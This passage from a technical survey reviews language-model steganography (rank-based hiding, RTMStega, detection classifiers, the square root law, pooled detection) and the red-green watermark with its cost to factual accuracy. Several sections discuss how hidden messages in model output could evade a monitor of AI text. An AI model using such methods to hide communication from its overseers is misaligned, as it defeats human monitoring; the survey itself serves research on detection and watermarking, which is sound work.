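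The new text makes sense only if the ranks are low, so the model must predict the secret text well. Chess games, computer code and Spanish worked. A sonnet in Roman dialect produced garbled English, and a string of random-looking characters produced a recipe that began "The recipe written from deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages". Senders encrypt the message first in schemes that preserve the distribution, but they can't do so here because encrypted text looks random. Secrecy therefore depends on the prompt alone. The method also needs a better model than GPT-2.

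Norelli and Bronstein measured a text's plausibility by adding up the log-probabilities that Llama 3 8B gave to its tokens. They scored 1,000 Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens and too recent to be in the model's training data. They chose three of these posts, one of average probability, one two standard deviations above average and one two below, and hid each in 100 new texts using different prompts. All the new texts fell within the range of the real posts, while random English words fell outside it. This test is fairly easy to pass because Reddit posts vary widely in topic and style.

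On average, however, the new texts were less probable than the posts hidden in them, and the same was true with a different model, Phi-3. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", a model gives "Caesar" a probability of over 95%, so normal sampling almost always produces it. In a text that hides another, "Caesar" appears only if the next rank on the list is 1. In an article from *The Economist* that Norelli and Bronstein examined, only about 40% of the tokens had rank 1.

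If a model is 95% sure of the next token but that token appears only 40% of the time, the divergence at that point is at least 1.65 bits. About six such places would be enough for detection at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. An outsider who doesn't know the secret prompt can't compute the exact probabilities, but a near-certain word like "Caesar" can usually be predicted from the words just before it.

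Norelli and Bronstein found some prompts that gave texts about as probable as the original. A sender pressed to reveal the key could therefore hand over a false prompt that decodes to something harmless. They also warn that a company could hide an unfiltered model's answers inside a safe model's replies.

*A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RTMStega, which also uses ranks but allows encryption. The sender converts the secret text to ranks, gives common ranks short binary codes and scrambles the resulting bits with a key. The sender then hides the scrambled bits in the cover text three at a time, using each group to pick one of the model's eight most likely tokens. The sender does this only where the choice among those eight has at least 1.8 bits of entropy. Elsewhere, the model samples normally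 and the token carries no hidden bits.

Jiang and colleagues measure payload as the length of the secret message divided by the length of the cover text. RTMStega reached 15% to 17% with Qwen2.5-7B and about 10% with a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. ADG, Meteor and Discop reached 3% to 6%. A 2,000-character page could hide a message of about 200 to 340 characters with RTMStega and 60 to 120 with the others. Perplexity stayed within 4% of that of ordinary sampling.

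The comparison favors RTMStega because Jiang and colleagues compressed its messages with a language model but used only a simple Huffman code for the other three methods. Better compression would have raised the other methods' figures too. Wherever RTMStega hides bits, it chooses each of the eight tokens equally often, regardless of their probabilities. Its inventors acknowledge that they have not proved it secure.

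### Why text that reads well can be easier to detect

Designers of early schemes assumed that better text would also be harder to detect. For example, the 2018 paper *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* uses perplexity to measure how much text differs statistically from normal text, and reports that perplexity rises as the sender hides more bits.

Yang and colleagues found in 2021 that as a scheme hides more bits per word, its text becomes less readable, but its statistics can move closer to those of human writing. They called this the Psic effect, short for perceptual-statistical imperceptibility conflict. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) describes it as an inverse relationship between how well a text fools people and how well it evades statistical tests.

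Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) reproduced the effect with film reviews in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*. They measured the distance from human reviews with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

| Scheme | Payload, bits per word | Perplexity | Divergence from human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman coding, Yang and colleagues | 1.98 | 10.2 | 0.303 |
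| | 2.68 | 12.8 | 0.268 |
| | 3.35 | 17.0 | 0.227 |
| Arithmetic coding, Ziegler and colleagues | 1.89 | 10.4 | 0.236 |
| | 2.53 | 12.9 | 0.221 |
| | 3.14 | 16.7 | 0.204 |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.91 | 8.8 | 0.179 |
| | 2.42 | 13.7 | 0.184 |
| | 3.38 | 45.0 | 0.186 |

Lin and colleagues caution that these measures can rank settings of the same scheme, but not different schemes. In each of the first two schemes, the text becomes harder to read but statistically more like human writing as the payload rises.

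This is because people don't always choose the most likely word. Only 40% of the tokens in the *Economist* article had rank 1. A low-payload scheme that picks only from the top of the list leaves out the names, odd details and unexpected turns that make up much of human writing, and a program can detect the resulting smoothness. Hiding more bits brings in less likely words, often in the wrong places, so the word frequencies look more human even if the sentences don't. One review that Lin and colleagues generated with ADG, at almost 5 bits per word, reads: "Richian is condemned to discover the facts that blackmails people through them."

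The four-word example shows the same conflict. At a temperature of 0.5, arithmetic coding gives lower perplexity than normal sampling, but a detector needs only 56 tokens to detect it. At a temperature of 2, perplexity is higher than normal and the detector needs 157 tokens.

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by showing a chat model, Llama 2, two real reviews, asking for a similar sentence, and generating it with Huffman coding. The divergence no longer fell as the payload rose. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their sentences to those from ordinary arithmetic coding about 1.9 times as often as the reverse. But perplexity rose fivefold between 1.9 and 3.4 bits per word, so a large payload still reduces text quality.

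### How well classifiers detect these schemes

Lin and colleagues tested three classifiers on text carrying about 2.5 bits per word. The classifiers were right 94% to 97% of the time on Yang and colleagues' Huffman scheme, 85% to 92% on arithmetic coding and 80% to 90% on Lin and colleagues' own scheme. Lin and colleagues left out schemes that carry about 5 bits per word or more, noting that some of these reduce classifier accuracy to almost 50% even though their text is very poor.

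A better classifier can use the text's poor quality as evidence of a hidden message. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 on film reviews, news and tweets, and used them to generate sentences with hidden messages. They mixed 10,000 of these with 10,000 human sentences for each combination of text source and steganographic scheme. They fine-tuned Llama-7B to label each sentence, adjusting fewer than 0.1% of its parameters, and compared it with seven older detectors. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the best older detector, followed by Llama's.

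| Source | Arithmetic coding | Huffman coding | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 74%, 89% | 82%, 91% | 73%, 89% |
| News | 71%, 88% | 79%, 90% | 72%, 88% |
| Tweets | 68%, 79% | 72%, 82% | 67%, 78% |

The older detectors did best against Huffman coding, whose sentences had much lower perplexity than human ones (119 versus 254 for film reviews, and 110 versus 254 for news). They did worse against arithmetic coding and ADG, whose perplexity was close to the human level. Llama's accuracy varied much less between schemes, and without fine-tuning it did little better than chance.

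The fine-tuned models were more accurate on longer sentences. They were right less than 80% of the time on sentences of under 10 tokens, at least 90% of the time above 20 tokens and every time above 70. Tweets averaged only about 10 tokens, which partly explains the lower figures in the last row. Among sentences of the same length, the models misclassified those with low perplexity more often. Readable text therefore still helps the sender evade a detector that uses meaning as well as statistics.

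Bai and colleagues also trained a general detector on a mixture of sources and schemes. On film reviews, it detected 94% of the texts from arithmetic coding, 90% from ADG and 84% from Huffman coding, and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the human reviews. On news, it wrongly flagged 12.4% of the human texts. These false-positive rates are far too high for screening large amounts of text. If one review in a thousand held a message hidden with ADG, only about one in sixty flagged reviews would contain a hidden message.

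The same detector caught 76% of the film reviews from Discop, which doesn't change the model's distribution at all. Bai and colleagues compared sentences carrying hidden messages with human sentences, so the detector must have picked up the difference between human writing and the model's own output, not a trace of the message. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021), which introduced ADG, counts that difference as a separate distortion.

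Jiang and colleagues removed this gap from their test by comparing RTMStega's output with ordinary text from the same model. Three classifiers scored between 49% and 57%, which Jiang and colleagues conclude is no better than guessing. But the best classifier scored 56% or 57% on all three datasets after training on only about 1,200 texts, which suggests a weak trace that more training data might make easier to detect. The researchers did not test a more direct check, in which a warden with the same model and prompt looks at whether the eight most likely tokens appear equally often.

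For someone monitoring an AI model, the relevant comparison is between steganographic text and ordinary model output. All the text they see comes from a model, so a detector that has mainly learned to tell machine text from human text would flag nearly everything.

Few researchers have used large language models as detectors. Yan and colleagues found in their August 2026 survey that only five of 60 detection methods could be built on one. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024), for instance, fine-tunes a large model to extract features and feeds them to a small classifier. Most of the 60 methods were tested on human-written tweets or film reviews from collections published in 2009 and 2011.

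## The square root law for imperfect hiding

A sender who doesn't know exactly how often each word appears in normal text can't match its distribution, so every hidden bit leaves a small statistical trace. These traces add up over a long text. To keep the risk of detection constant, the sender has to hide less per word as the text gets longer. The safe payload therefore grows only with the square root of the length, which is known as the square root law. A cover four times as large can hold only twice as much, as Filler (2011) points out in *Imperfect Stegosystems*. Researchers have worked out the law mainly for digital images, but the mathematics is the same for any sequence of symbols.

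### Deriving the law

Suppose an author often chooses between "big" and "large", and picks "big" 70% of the time, independently each time. The warden knows this figure, but a sender who wants to hide a message in the author's text does not. The sender and receiver use a secret key to select a fraction b of the choices. At each selected place, the sender writes "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. On average, half the bits in the encrypted message are 0s, so "big" appears at half of the selected places. Across all the choices, its share falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.2b.

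The KL divergence from normal text is zero when b is zero, and it can't be negative. The curve of divergence against b therefore has its lowest point at zero, and close to that point it is nearly a parabola, so doubling b quadruples the divergence. If a word normally has probability p, but probability q at the selected places, the divergence per choice for small b is approximately

D ≈ b²(q − p)² / [2p(1 − p)]

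in nats. In this example it is 0.095b². The choices are independent, so n of them have a total divergence of 0.095nb².

Suppose the sender will accept a total relative entropy of 0.1 bits, or 0.069 nats. By Cachin's bound, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer will then miss the message at least 93% of the time. Setting 0.095nb² equal to 0.069 gives b = 0.85/√n. The sender hides one bit in each of the nb = 0.85√n selected places, which comes to 85 bits in 10,000 choices, 171 bits in 40,000 and 853 bits in a million.

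The same result follows from counting words. In 10,000 normal choices, the author writes "big" about 7,000 times, with a standard deviation of 46. Hiding 85 bits lowers the expected count by only 17, which is easily mistaken for chance. If the sender used 10% of the choices to hide bits, the count would fall by 200, more than four standard deviations. In a million choices, using 10% would lower the count by 20,000, while the standard deviation would be 458. At a constant rate of hiding, the drop in the count grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with √n.

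*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a short proof of the law for independent symbols. If the payload grows faster than √n, a warden who only counts symbols will eventually be right almost every time. If it grows more slowly, the total divergence shrinks towards zero and even the best detector ends up doing no better than guessing.

When the payload grows exactly as √n, the safe amount depends on how strongly each hidden bit disturbs the cover. Filler recommends comparing imperfect schemes by their root rate, the number of hidden bits divided by the square root of the cover size. The root rate in the example is 0.85. Bits per symbol is a poor measure for such schemes because the safe value falls as the cover gets longer. For the same reason, a payload in bits per token is hard to interpret without the text's length if the scheme distorts the language model's distribution.

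Words in a real text are not independent. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) extended the proof to Markov chains, where the probabilities for each symbol depend on the symbol before it. They assume that these probabilities stay the same throughout the cover and that the sender makes each change independently of the others.

### The log factor and the key

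A sender can hide more than one bit per change, because the choice of which symbol to change also carries information. With three binary symbols, x, y and z, the receiver can read one message bit from whether x and z differ, and another from whether y and z differ. Changing x flips only the first bit, changing y flips only the second, and changing z flips both. The sender can hide any two bits by changing at most one of the three symbols. A larger code of the same kind can hide ten bits in 1,023 symbols with at most one change.

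A longer cover offers more places for each change, which adds a factor of log n to the payload. Bash and colleagues put the safe payload at about √n log n bits, hidden with about √n changes. The extra factor is available only if the cover arrives unaltered. In the code above, one wrong symbol among the 1,023 would corrupt the ten-bit message.

The sender and receiver must also share a secret key, again of about √n log n bits. Listing randomly chosen positions in order can take more bits than the message. Ker reports a proof that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key, there are too few possible sets of positions, and a nearly perfect detector exists. That detector might have to try every key, so a warden with limited computing power could presumably still miss the hidden message.

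A separate limit applies when the hidden channel has no secret key and the warden can alter the cover. Li and Craver (2011) found in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than √n. Spreading a message over a larger cover therefore makes it easier to destroy, because the warden has to corrupt a smaller fraction of the cover.

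### Pooled detection over many texts

Splitting a message among many texts doesn't get around the law if the warden can use pooled detection, which combines the evidence from all of them. Ker proved this in 2007 for batches of separate covers. As Vlasov (2019) restates the theorem in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, a pooled detector approaches perfect accuracy if the total payload grows faster than the square root of the number of covers. If the payload grows more slowly and the sender spreads it equally, every pooled detector approaches random guessing.

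Suppose a sender writes 100 texts, each with a divergence of 0.1 bits. The same warden, examining a single text, will miss the message at least 93% of the time. Over all 100 texts, the divergence is 10 bits, and the guaranteed minimum miss rate falls to 0.1%. To restore the 93% minimum, the sender must hide a tenth as much in each text, so the 100 texts together carry only ten times what one text could carry alone at the same minimum.

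The sender also has to plan the total length in advance. In the "big" and "large" example, a sender who hides 85 bits in the first 10,000 choices has used up the acceptable risk, so writing another 30,000 choices doesn't make a further 86 bits safe. To hide 171 bits in 40,000 choices, the sender would have had to spread them evenly from the start. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, conclude that someone who hides messages in pictures on a social network account must likewise fix the maximum number of pictures beforehand and stop using the account for this purpose after reaching it.

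Pooling is harder in practice than in the theorem. The warden has to know which texts come from the same sender, and the best way to combine the evidence depends on how the sender divided the message. In 2010, Ker wrote that researchers did not yet have good pooling strategies. *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* (2023) describes experiments in which a sender hid messages at a constant rate and pooled detectors initially did worse as the batch grew.

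### Tests on images

Filler reports a direct test of the law on JPEG pictures, which store an image as rounded numbers called coefficients. The sender used the embedding operation of F5, a program that hides bits by moving non-zero coefficients towards zero. For each image size, measured by the number of usable non-zero coefficients, the experiment measured the largest payload that kept a trained detector's error rate at a fixed level. The payload grew as the size to the power 0.53 in one series and 0.54 in another, compared with the 0.5 that the law predicts. With these exponents, an image four times as large could hold about 2.1 times as much.

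Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three embedding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, and the detectors of the time behaved as the law predicts. By 2019, both hiding and detection had improved, so Vlasov repeated the tests on two collections of nearly 10,000 pictures each. The new embedding method mostly changed the rougher parts of a picture, where changes are harder to notice, and the detector used 22,510 statistical features.

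Vlasov tested payloads that stayed constant as the images grew and payloads that grew in proportion to √n, √n log n and n. The law again held, and growth in proportion to √n log n also appeared to fit. However, the images of different sizes were centre crops of the same pictures, so they may have differed in the difficulty of their content as well as in size.

In more recent experiments, the payload grew much faster when the sender used a detector to decide where to hide data. In *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024) report that the payload grew as the number of channel uses raised to the power 0.85, over at least tens of thousands of uses. At that rate, a hundred times as many images can hold about fifty times as much data, compared with ten times under the square root law.

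Dworetzky and Fridrich then varied who had which detector. They spread messages over batches of 16 to 4,096 images and adjusted the payload to keep the average of the warden's false alarm and miss rates at 20%.

| Detectors | Exponent of safe payload |
|---|---|
| Sender and warden use the same one | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Sender and warden use different ones | 0.13 to 0.83 |

The exponents can exceed 0.5 because some pictures hardly change a detector's score even when full of hidden data. A larger batch contains more of them, and a sender with the warden's detector can find them. Ker's theorem for senders who adapt to the content explicitly excludes hiding places with so little effect on detection. These payloads are also safe only from the detector used in the experiment, whereas the theorem covers every detector.

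The exponent was lowest, at 0.13, when the sender relied on an older detector and completely filled the pictures it rated safest, while the warden used a newer neural network. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the warden to keep the detector secret and use a different one from the sender's. Even a weaker detector lowers the exponent if it is different, although the sender may still be able to hide more data from it.

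### Covert radio communication

A similar law applies to a radio operator who wants to hide that they are transmitting. When nobody transmits, the warden receives only static. Bash and colleagues divide the time into n slots. The total power of the static over all slots is proportional to n on average, but varies by chance by an amount proportional to √n. The operator's total power must stay within that variation, or a simple power meter will reveal the signal.

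For very weak signals, the number of bits that get through is proportional to the power, so the operator can reliably send at most about √n bits. In one scheme, the two sides use a shared secret to pick about √n of the slots. The receiver ignores the rest, while the warden doesn't know which slots were picked and receives mostly static. The payload has no log factor because static corrupts the receiver's signal too.

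Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) show in *Reliable Deniable Communication* that the shared secret is unnecessary if the warden's reception is noisier than the receiver's. They also show that the square root limit can disappear if nobody knows the noise level in advance, only its range. The safe payload can then grow in proportion to n, because a warden who detects slightly more noise than expected can't tell whether it comes from a transmission or from the channel itself.

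A warden reading text may face the same uncertainty. Suppose the warden knows only that the author uses "big" between 69% and 71% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, a sender can use 5% of the choices for a message. This lowers the share to 69%, which is still within the warden's range, so counting "big" will never reveal the message. The sender can then hide 500 bits in 10,000 choices and 5,000 in 100,000.

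### Which assumption is realistic

Hiding is perfect when q equals p, and the payload then grows linearly with the length of the text. A sender who knows that the author uses "big" 70% of the time can use arithmetic coding to make "big" appear at 70% of the places that hold the message. The divergence is then zero for any b and any length of text. The sender can therefore use all 10,000 choices, at 0.88 bits each, and hide about 8,800 bits instead of 85. This is consistent with the square root law, which assumes that texts with and without a message have different distributions.

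Researchers disagree about which case is realistic. Filler argues that mathematicians can specify the distribution of an artificial source, such as random bits, but that nobody can do so for photographs. The distribution of photographs may even be unknowable, since they are samples of the real world. Filler, Ker and Fridrich therefore think perfectly secure hiding in digital media will probably never exist. Norelli and Bronstein similarly call it unrealistic to assume that anyone can calculate exactly how plausible every possible text is.

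Che and colleagues, by contrast, recommend taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt". They attribute the difference between the two results to a disagreement about which steganographic algorithms are realistic.

The proofs of the law also rely on simplified covers. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the law as a rule of thumb that has been robust in practice but had been proved only for artificial models of covers. The paper extends the theorem to some more complicated models in which neighbouring symbols influence each other.

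A sender who doesn't know the exact distribution of normal covers can estimate it from data. Bash and colleagues mention work showing that such an estimate can be enough to escape the square root law, because a sender with more data can imitate them more closely.

Suppose the sender estimates the author's preference for "big" from N earlier choices and then hides data in n new ones. The average squared error of the estimate is proportional to 1/N, so the expected total divergence is n/(2N) nats. To keep this below 0.069 nats, the sender needs to observe about seven times as many choices as the message will use. With that much data, the payload can again grow in proportion to n.

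Estimating the probabilities is feasible for one pair of words, but in real writing they change with every context, and most contexts occur only once. A sender can avoid estimating them by searching innocent texts for one that happens to encode the message, but this is slow. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) shows that if the sender can only sample from the source and knows nothing else about it except its entropy, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the rate of hiding. A payload that grows in proportion to the text's length is then possible in principle, but only at low rates.

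### Text from language models

A sender who samples text from a language model has the exact probability of every token, which is a level of knowledge Filler considers unattainable for photographs. Pang and Bai, as well as *STEALTH* (2026), therefore treat the model's own sampler as the source of innocent text. If the warden expects text from that model, the square root law doesn't limit the payload.

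Rounding errors make real software slightly imperfect, but they matter only if they are large enough to detect. Yan and Murawaki measured 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token for one scheme. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would need around 10¹⁵ tokens to detect errors that small.

The law does limit how far a sender can exceed the model's entropy. In the earlier four-word example, a detector needs 5,000 tokens to detect a sender who raises the temperature to 1.1. A text of that length could already hold 8,750 bits, and the higher temperature adds only about 200. With 20,000 tokens, the sender has to halve the temperature increase to stay equally safe, and gains about 400 bits on top of the 35,000 the text could already hold.

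When a model imitates another author or model, the exact distribution it has to match is unknown. If its writing differs from the target by 0.01 bits per token, a detector that uses the exact target distribution needs about 1,000 tokens to tell them apart at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, whether or not the text holds a message. This limits the total length of text that can be sent safely, and therefore the payload. The payload can keep growing with the square root of the text's length only if most of the text is genuine and the sender alters a smaller share of it as the length increases.

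No monitor has an exact description of how a particular person writes, so an imitation of a person may escape detection for much longer. Imitating another language model is riskier, because a monitor with access to that model can calculate the probabilities exactly.

Suppose a sender who alters genuine text can safely hide 30 bits in 1,000 tokens. The table below compares how the payload would grow under the square root law, with and without the log factor, and under perfect hiding at the same initial rate.

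| Tokens | Safe bits, square root law | Safe bits, with log factor | Bits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 72 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 500 | 3,000 |

Under the square root law, 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would hold 300 bits, or 37 characters. If the sender divided the tokens into 100 texts of 1,000 each and the monitor pooled the evidence, each text could hold only 3 bits. If the monitor judged each text separately, the sender could hide 30 bits in each and 3,000 in total.

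Nobody appears to have published a test of the square root law on text from language models. Bai and colleagues found that their detectors did better on longer sentences, as expected when the payload grows with length, but they did not measure how much a sender could hide at a constant risk of detection. The existing proofs don't settle the question either, because each symbol in a Markov chain depends only on the one before it, whereas a language model's next token can depend on a name or an instruction thousands of tokens earlier.

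## The red-green watermark and its cost in text quality

A company that wants to recognise its own model's text needs to hide only one fact, that the model wrote it, and can spread the evidence over hundreds of tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing this by biasing the model towards a secret part of the vocabulary that changes from token to token. The bias alters the model's distribution, and a stronger bias damages the text more.

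### How the scheme works

Before each token, the company's software takes four steps:

1. It feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list is typically a half or a quarter of the vocabulary.
3. It adds a constant, the strength δ, to the model's score for every green token.
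4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the draw by e^δ, which is 7.4 when δ is 2. In the earlier example, suppose "letter" and "window" are green after "She opened the", while "door" and "box" are red. With δ = 2, the probability of "letter" rises from 25% to 54%, and the probability of "door" falls from 50% to 15%.

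Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. Detecting it takes only 16 tokens, but it would often stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". Adding δ instead mostly spares such words, because a nearly certain token has a large enough lead that the model usually still picks it when it is red.

The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes the split for each token from the token before it, counts the green tokens, and calculates

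z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where G is the number of green tokens, T the total number and γ the green fraction of the vocabulary. Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If half the vocabulary is green and a share g of the text's tokens are green, the formula becomes z = (2g − 1)√T.

If 75% of the tokens are green, z is 0.5√T and reaches the threshold of 4 at 64 tokens, with 48 green tokens instead of the expected 32. If only 60% are green, z is 0.2√T and reaches 4 at 400 tokens, with 240 green tokens instead of 200. These lengths are for an average text, so about half of the marked texts would still fall below the threshold. Detecting 95% of them takes about 120 tokens at a green share of 75% and about 790 at 60%.

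A threshold of z = 4 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.00003, or one unmarked text in 30,000. A website that checked a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 30. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw at most one false alarm in each of their test runs, but with about 500 texts per run they could not have measured a rate this low. The calculation also treats every token as independent. A repeated phrase has the same colours every time, so an unmarked text that keeps repeating one could get a high score by chance. Counting each pair of neighbouring tokens only once would avoid this.

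The watermark can carry slightly more information if the company uses several keys. If each of 1,024 customers has a different key, the matching key identifies who requested the text, which is 10 bits of information. The detector must then test 1,024 keys, any of which could give a false positive, so it needs a threshold of about z = 5.4 to keep the same overall false positive rate. At a green share of 75%, reaching that threshold takes about 117 tokens. The payload is then less than 0.1 bits per token, compared with the 0.7 to 1.6 bits per token that Pang and Bai hid in chatbot answers.

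### Why code and factual answers are hard to mark

The green share depends on both δ and how widely the model spreads probability across tokens. The table below gives the average green share and the number of tokens at which z reaches 4. It assumes that half the vocabulary is green and that one token is more likely than any other, with the remaining probability spread thinly over the rest.

| Probability of the likeliest token | Green share, δ = 1 | Tokens needed | Green share, δ = 2 | Tokens needed |
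|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 73% | 75 | 88% | 28 |
| 50% | 68% | 120 | 83% | 36 |
| 90% | 55% | 1,400 | 64% | 215 |
| 99% | 50.6% | 118,000 | 51.8% | 13,000 |

The watermark can change little in text that is almost fixed by what comes before it. A person and a model would write nearly the same thing to finish the first line of a standard loop over an array, or to answer a question about the capital of France. A long text that mixes predictable and open passages can still carry a detectable watermark, but most of the evidence comes from the open passages.

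Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower limit on the expected green share for any distribution. The limit is based on spike entropy, S = Σ p/(1 + cp), where c depends on δ and γ. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, c is 0.76 and the expected green share is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy. This limit runs from 50%, when one token has all the probability, to 88%, when the probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

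They tested this setting on news text from OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. The average spike entropy was 0.807, so the theorem guaranteed an average of at least 142 green tokens in 200. The actual average was 159.5, and 98.4% of the texts reached z = 4. The misses were mostly low-entropy texts, typically ones in which the model was reciting training data. One was a sports interview that the model reproduced almost word for word, with or without the watermark. The detector missed none of the texts in the top three quarters by entropy.

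Chat models usually have less choice than older models like this one, so the same δ needs more text to produce a detectable watermark.

### The best choice of strength

In *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat the distortion required for a given amount of detectability as an optimisation problem. They look for the bias that raises the average probability of a green token by a set amount with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The bias may differ between tokens and between positions in the text.

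The best solution turns out to be the original one, with the same δ for every green token at every position. If the green tokens have a total probability of P before the bias and g after it, the divergence at that position is

D = g ln(g/P) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − P))

in nats. Differentiating this shows that a small further increase in g adds δ times that increase to the divergence. If δ were 3 at one position and 1 at another, the company could therefore move some of the bias from the first to the second, keep the same expected number of green tokens and distort the text less. It can make no more such savings once δ is equal everywhere.

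*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule by maximising the expected green count under a penalty on KL divergence. The rule is best only when distortion is measured by KL divergence. Limiting the rise in perplexity instead produces different watermarks.

Even when δ is constant within each text, different texts may need different values. Cai and colleagues compare a question about the capital of the United Kingdom with one about a favourite colour. The first leaves less choice in the answer, so it needs a different δ to reach the same level of detectability. Using one δ for all prompts marks some texts too weakly and distorts others more than necessary. δ also has to suit the green fraction. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, making only a tenth of the vocabulary green gave the best trade-off between z-score and perplexity.

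Cai and colleagues therefore adjust δ while the model writes. After every token, their software compares the rise in green probability with the target, then increases δ if the rise is too small or lowers δ if the rise is too large. The average divergence approaches the optimum as the text gets longer. But predictable text needs the largest δ, so making the output equally detectable for every prompt biases factual answers the most.

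They also give a limit on any detector. If the total divergence over a text is D nats, the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − √(1 − e^−D). Keeping their sum below 5% therefore requires a total divergence of at least 2.3 nats. This divergence is measured for the distribution under a particular key. A scheme can preserve the model's distribution on average over all keys and still change it considerably under each one.

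The next table shows the gains from raising δ. The second to fourth columns are calculated for an even split of probability between green and red tokens. The last two give Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results for 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, with half the vocabulary green.

| δ | Green share | KL divergence, nats per token | Tokens for z = 4 | Perplexity | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
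| 0 | 50% | 0 | – | 5.1 | – |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 75 | 5.4 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 28 | 6.2 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.65 | 17 | 9.1 | 99.6% |

Raising δ from 2 to 5 doubles the divergence and increases perplexity by almost half, but the detector catches only about one more text in a hundred. The extra bias mainly affects words that the model should not change. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99% and is red. The model writes a different token 1% of the time without the watermark, 4% of the time at δ = 2, and 43% of the time at δ = 5.

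### Measured loss of quality

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the red-green watermark's effect on text quality as negligible. They measured quality mainly by perplexity, which doesn't reliably show whether a date or a drug name is still correct.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, tested factual accuracy directly. They asked each model 1,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and compared its accuracy with and without the watermark. They adjusted the watermark's strength until the detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

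| Texts detected | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 12.9 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| 98% | 22.3 | 23.1 | 22.7 |

The watermark damaged numbers and dates most. SWEET, a version of the scheme that doesn't watermark low-entropy tokens, did no better and lost 15 points on Llama at 90% detection. Presumably it had to bias the remaining tokens more strongly to reach the same detection rate.

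Ye and colleagues attribute the errors to two effects. The bias can replace the right token with a wrong one, and it can change earlier words so that the model attends less to the passage. When they stopped the watermark from biasing tokens that carried facts from the passage, the loss on Llama at 90% detection fell from 12.9 to 2.4 points. When they also strengthened the model's attention to those facts, it fell to 0.9. The errors that remained after the first remedy became more common later in the answer, which supports the second explanation. Both remedies require knowing which parts of the prompt matter, which is easier with a supplied passage than in open conversation.

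Perplexity on Llama rose from 1.45 without the watermark to 3.0 at 50% detection and 13.0 at 90%. At 90% detection, DoLa, a separate technique for reducing factual errors, lowered perplexity to 2.8 but recovered only a quarter of the lost accuracy, leaving a loss of 9.6 points.

Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, found much smaller losses of accuracy on medical exam questions than Ye and colleagues did in their tests, even at 99% detection. Most of the general-purpose models they tested, including Llama 3.1 70B, stayed within the normal range of variation. Two differences in the tests probably explain much of the difference in results. On the medical questions, the models typically wrote 250 to 450 words of reasoning, which lets a weaker bias reach the same detection rate. They also only had to choose the right letter at the end, which they can do even after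 getting several details wrong.

Rieff and colleagues therefore used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for errors in the reasoning. The table shows how the red-green watermark affected the models that degraded most across all five of the study's watermarks. The first two models answered text questions, and the other two answered questions about medical images.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, points | Extra invented terms per 100 answers | Extra misused terms per 100 answers |
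|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 81.4% | −0.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.6% | −17.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 24.1% | −2.6 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Lingshu-7B | 23.9% | −0.8 | 13.2 | 2.4 |

The stable accuracy of the last two models is not very informative, because guessing among five options would score 20%. For Phi-4, the share of answers that were correct but contained faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 20.9%. Errors from the various watermarks included "plutonium channels" where the unmarked text had "potassium channels". A physician who checked 500 answers agreed well with Gemini on invented terms but only moderately on misused ones, so the last column is less reliable.

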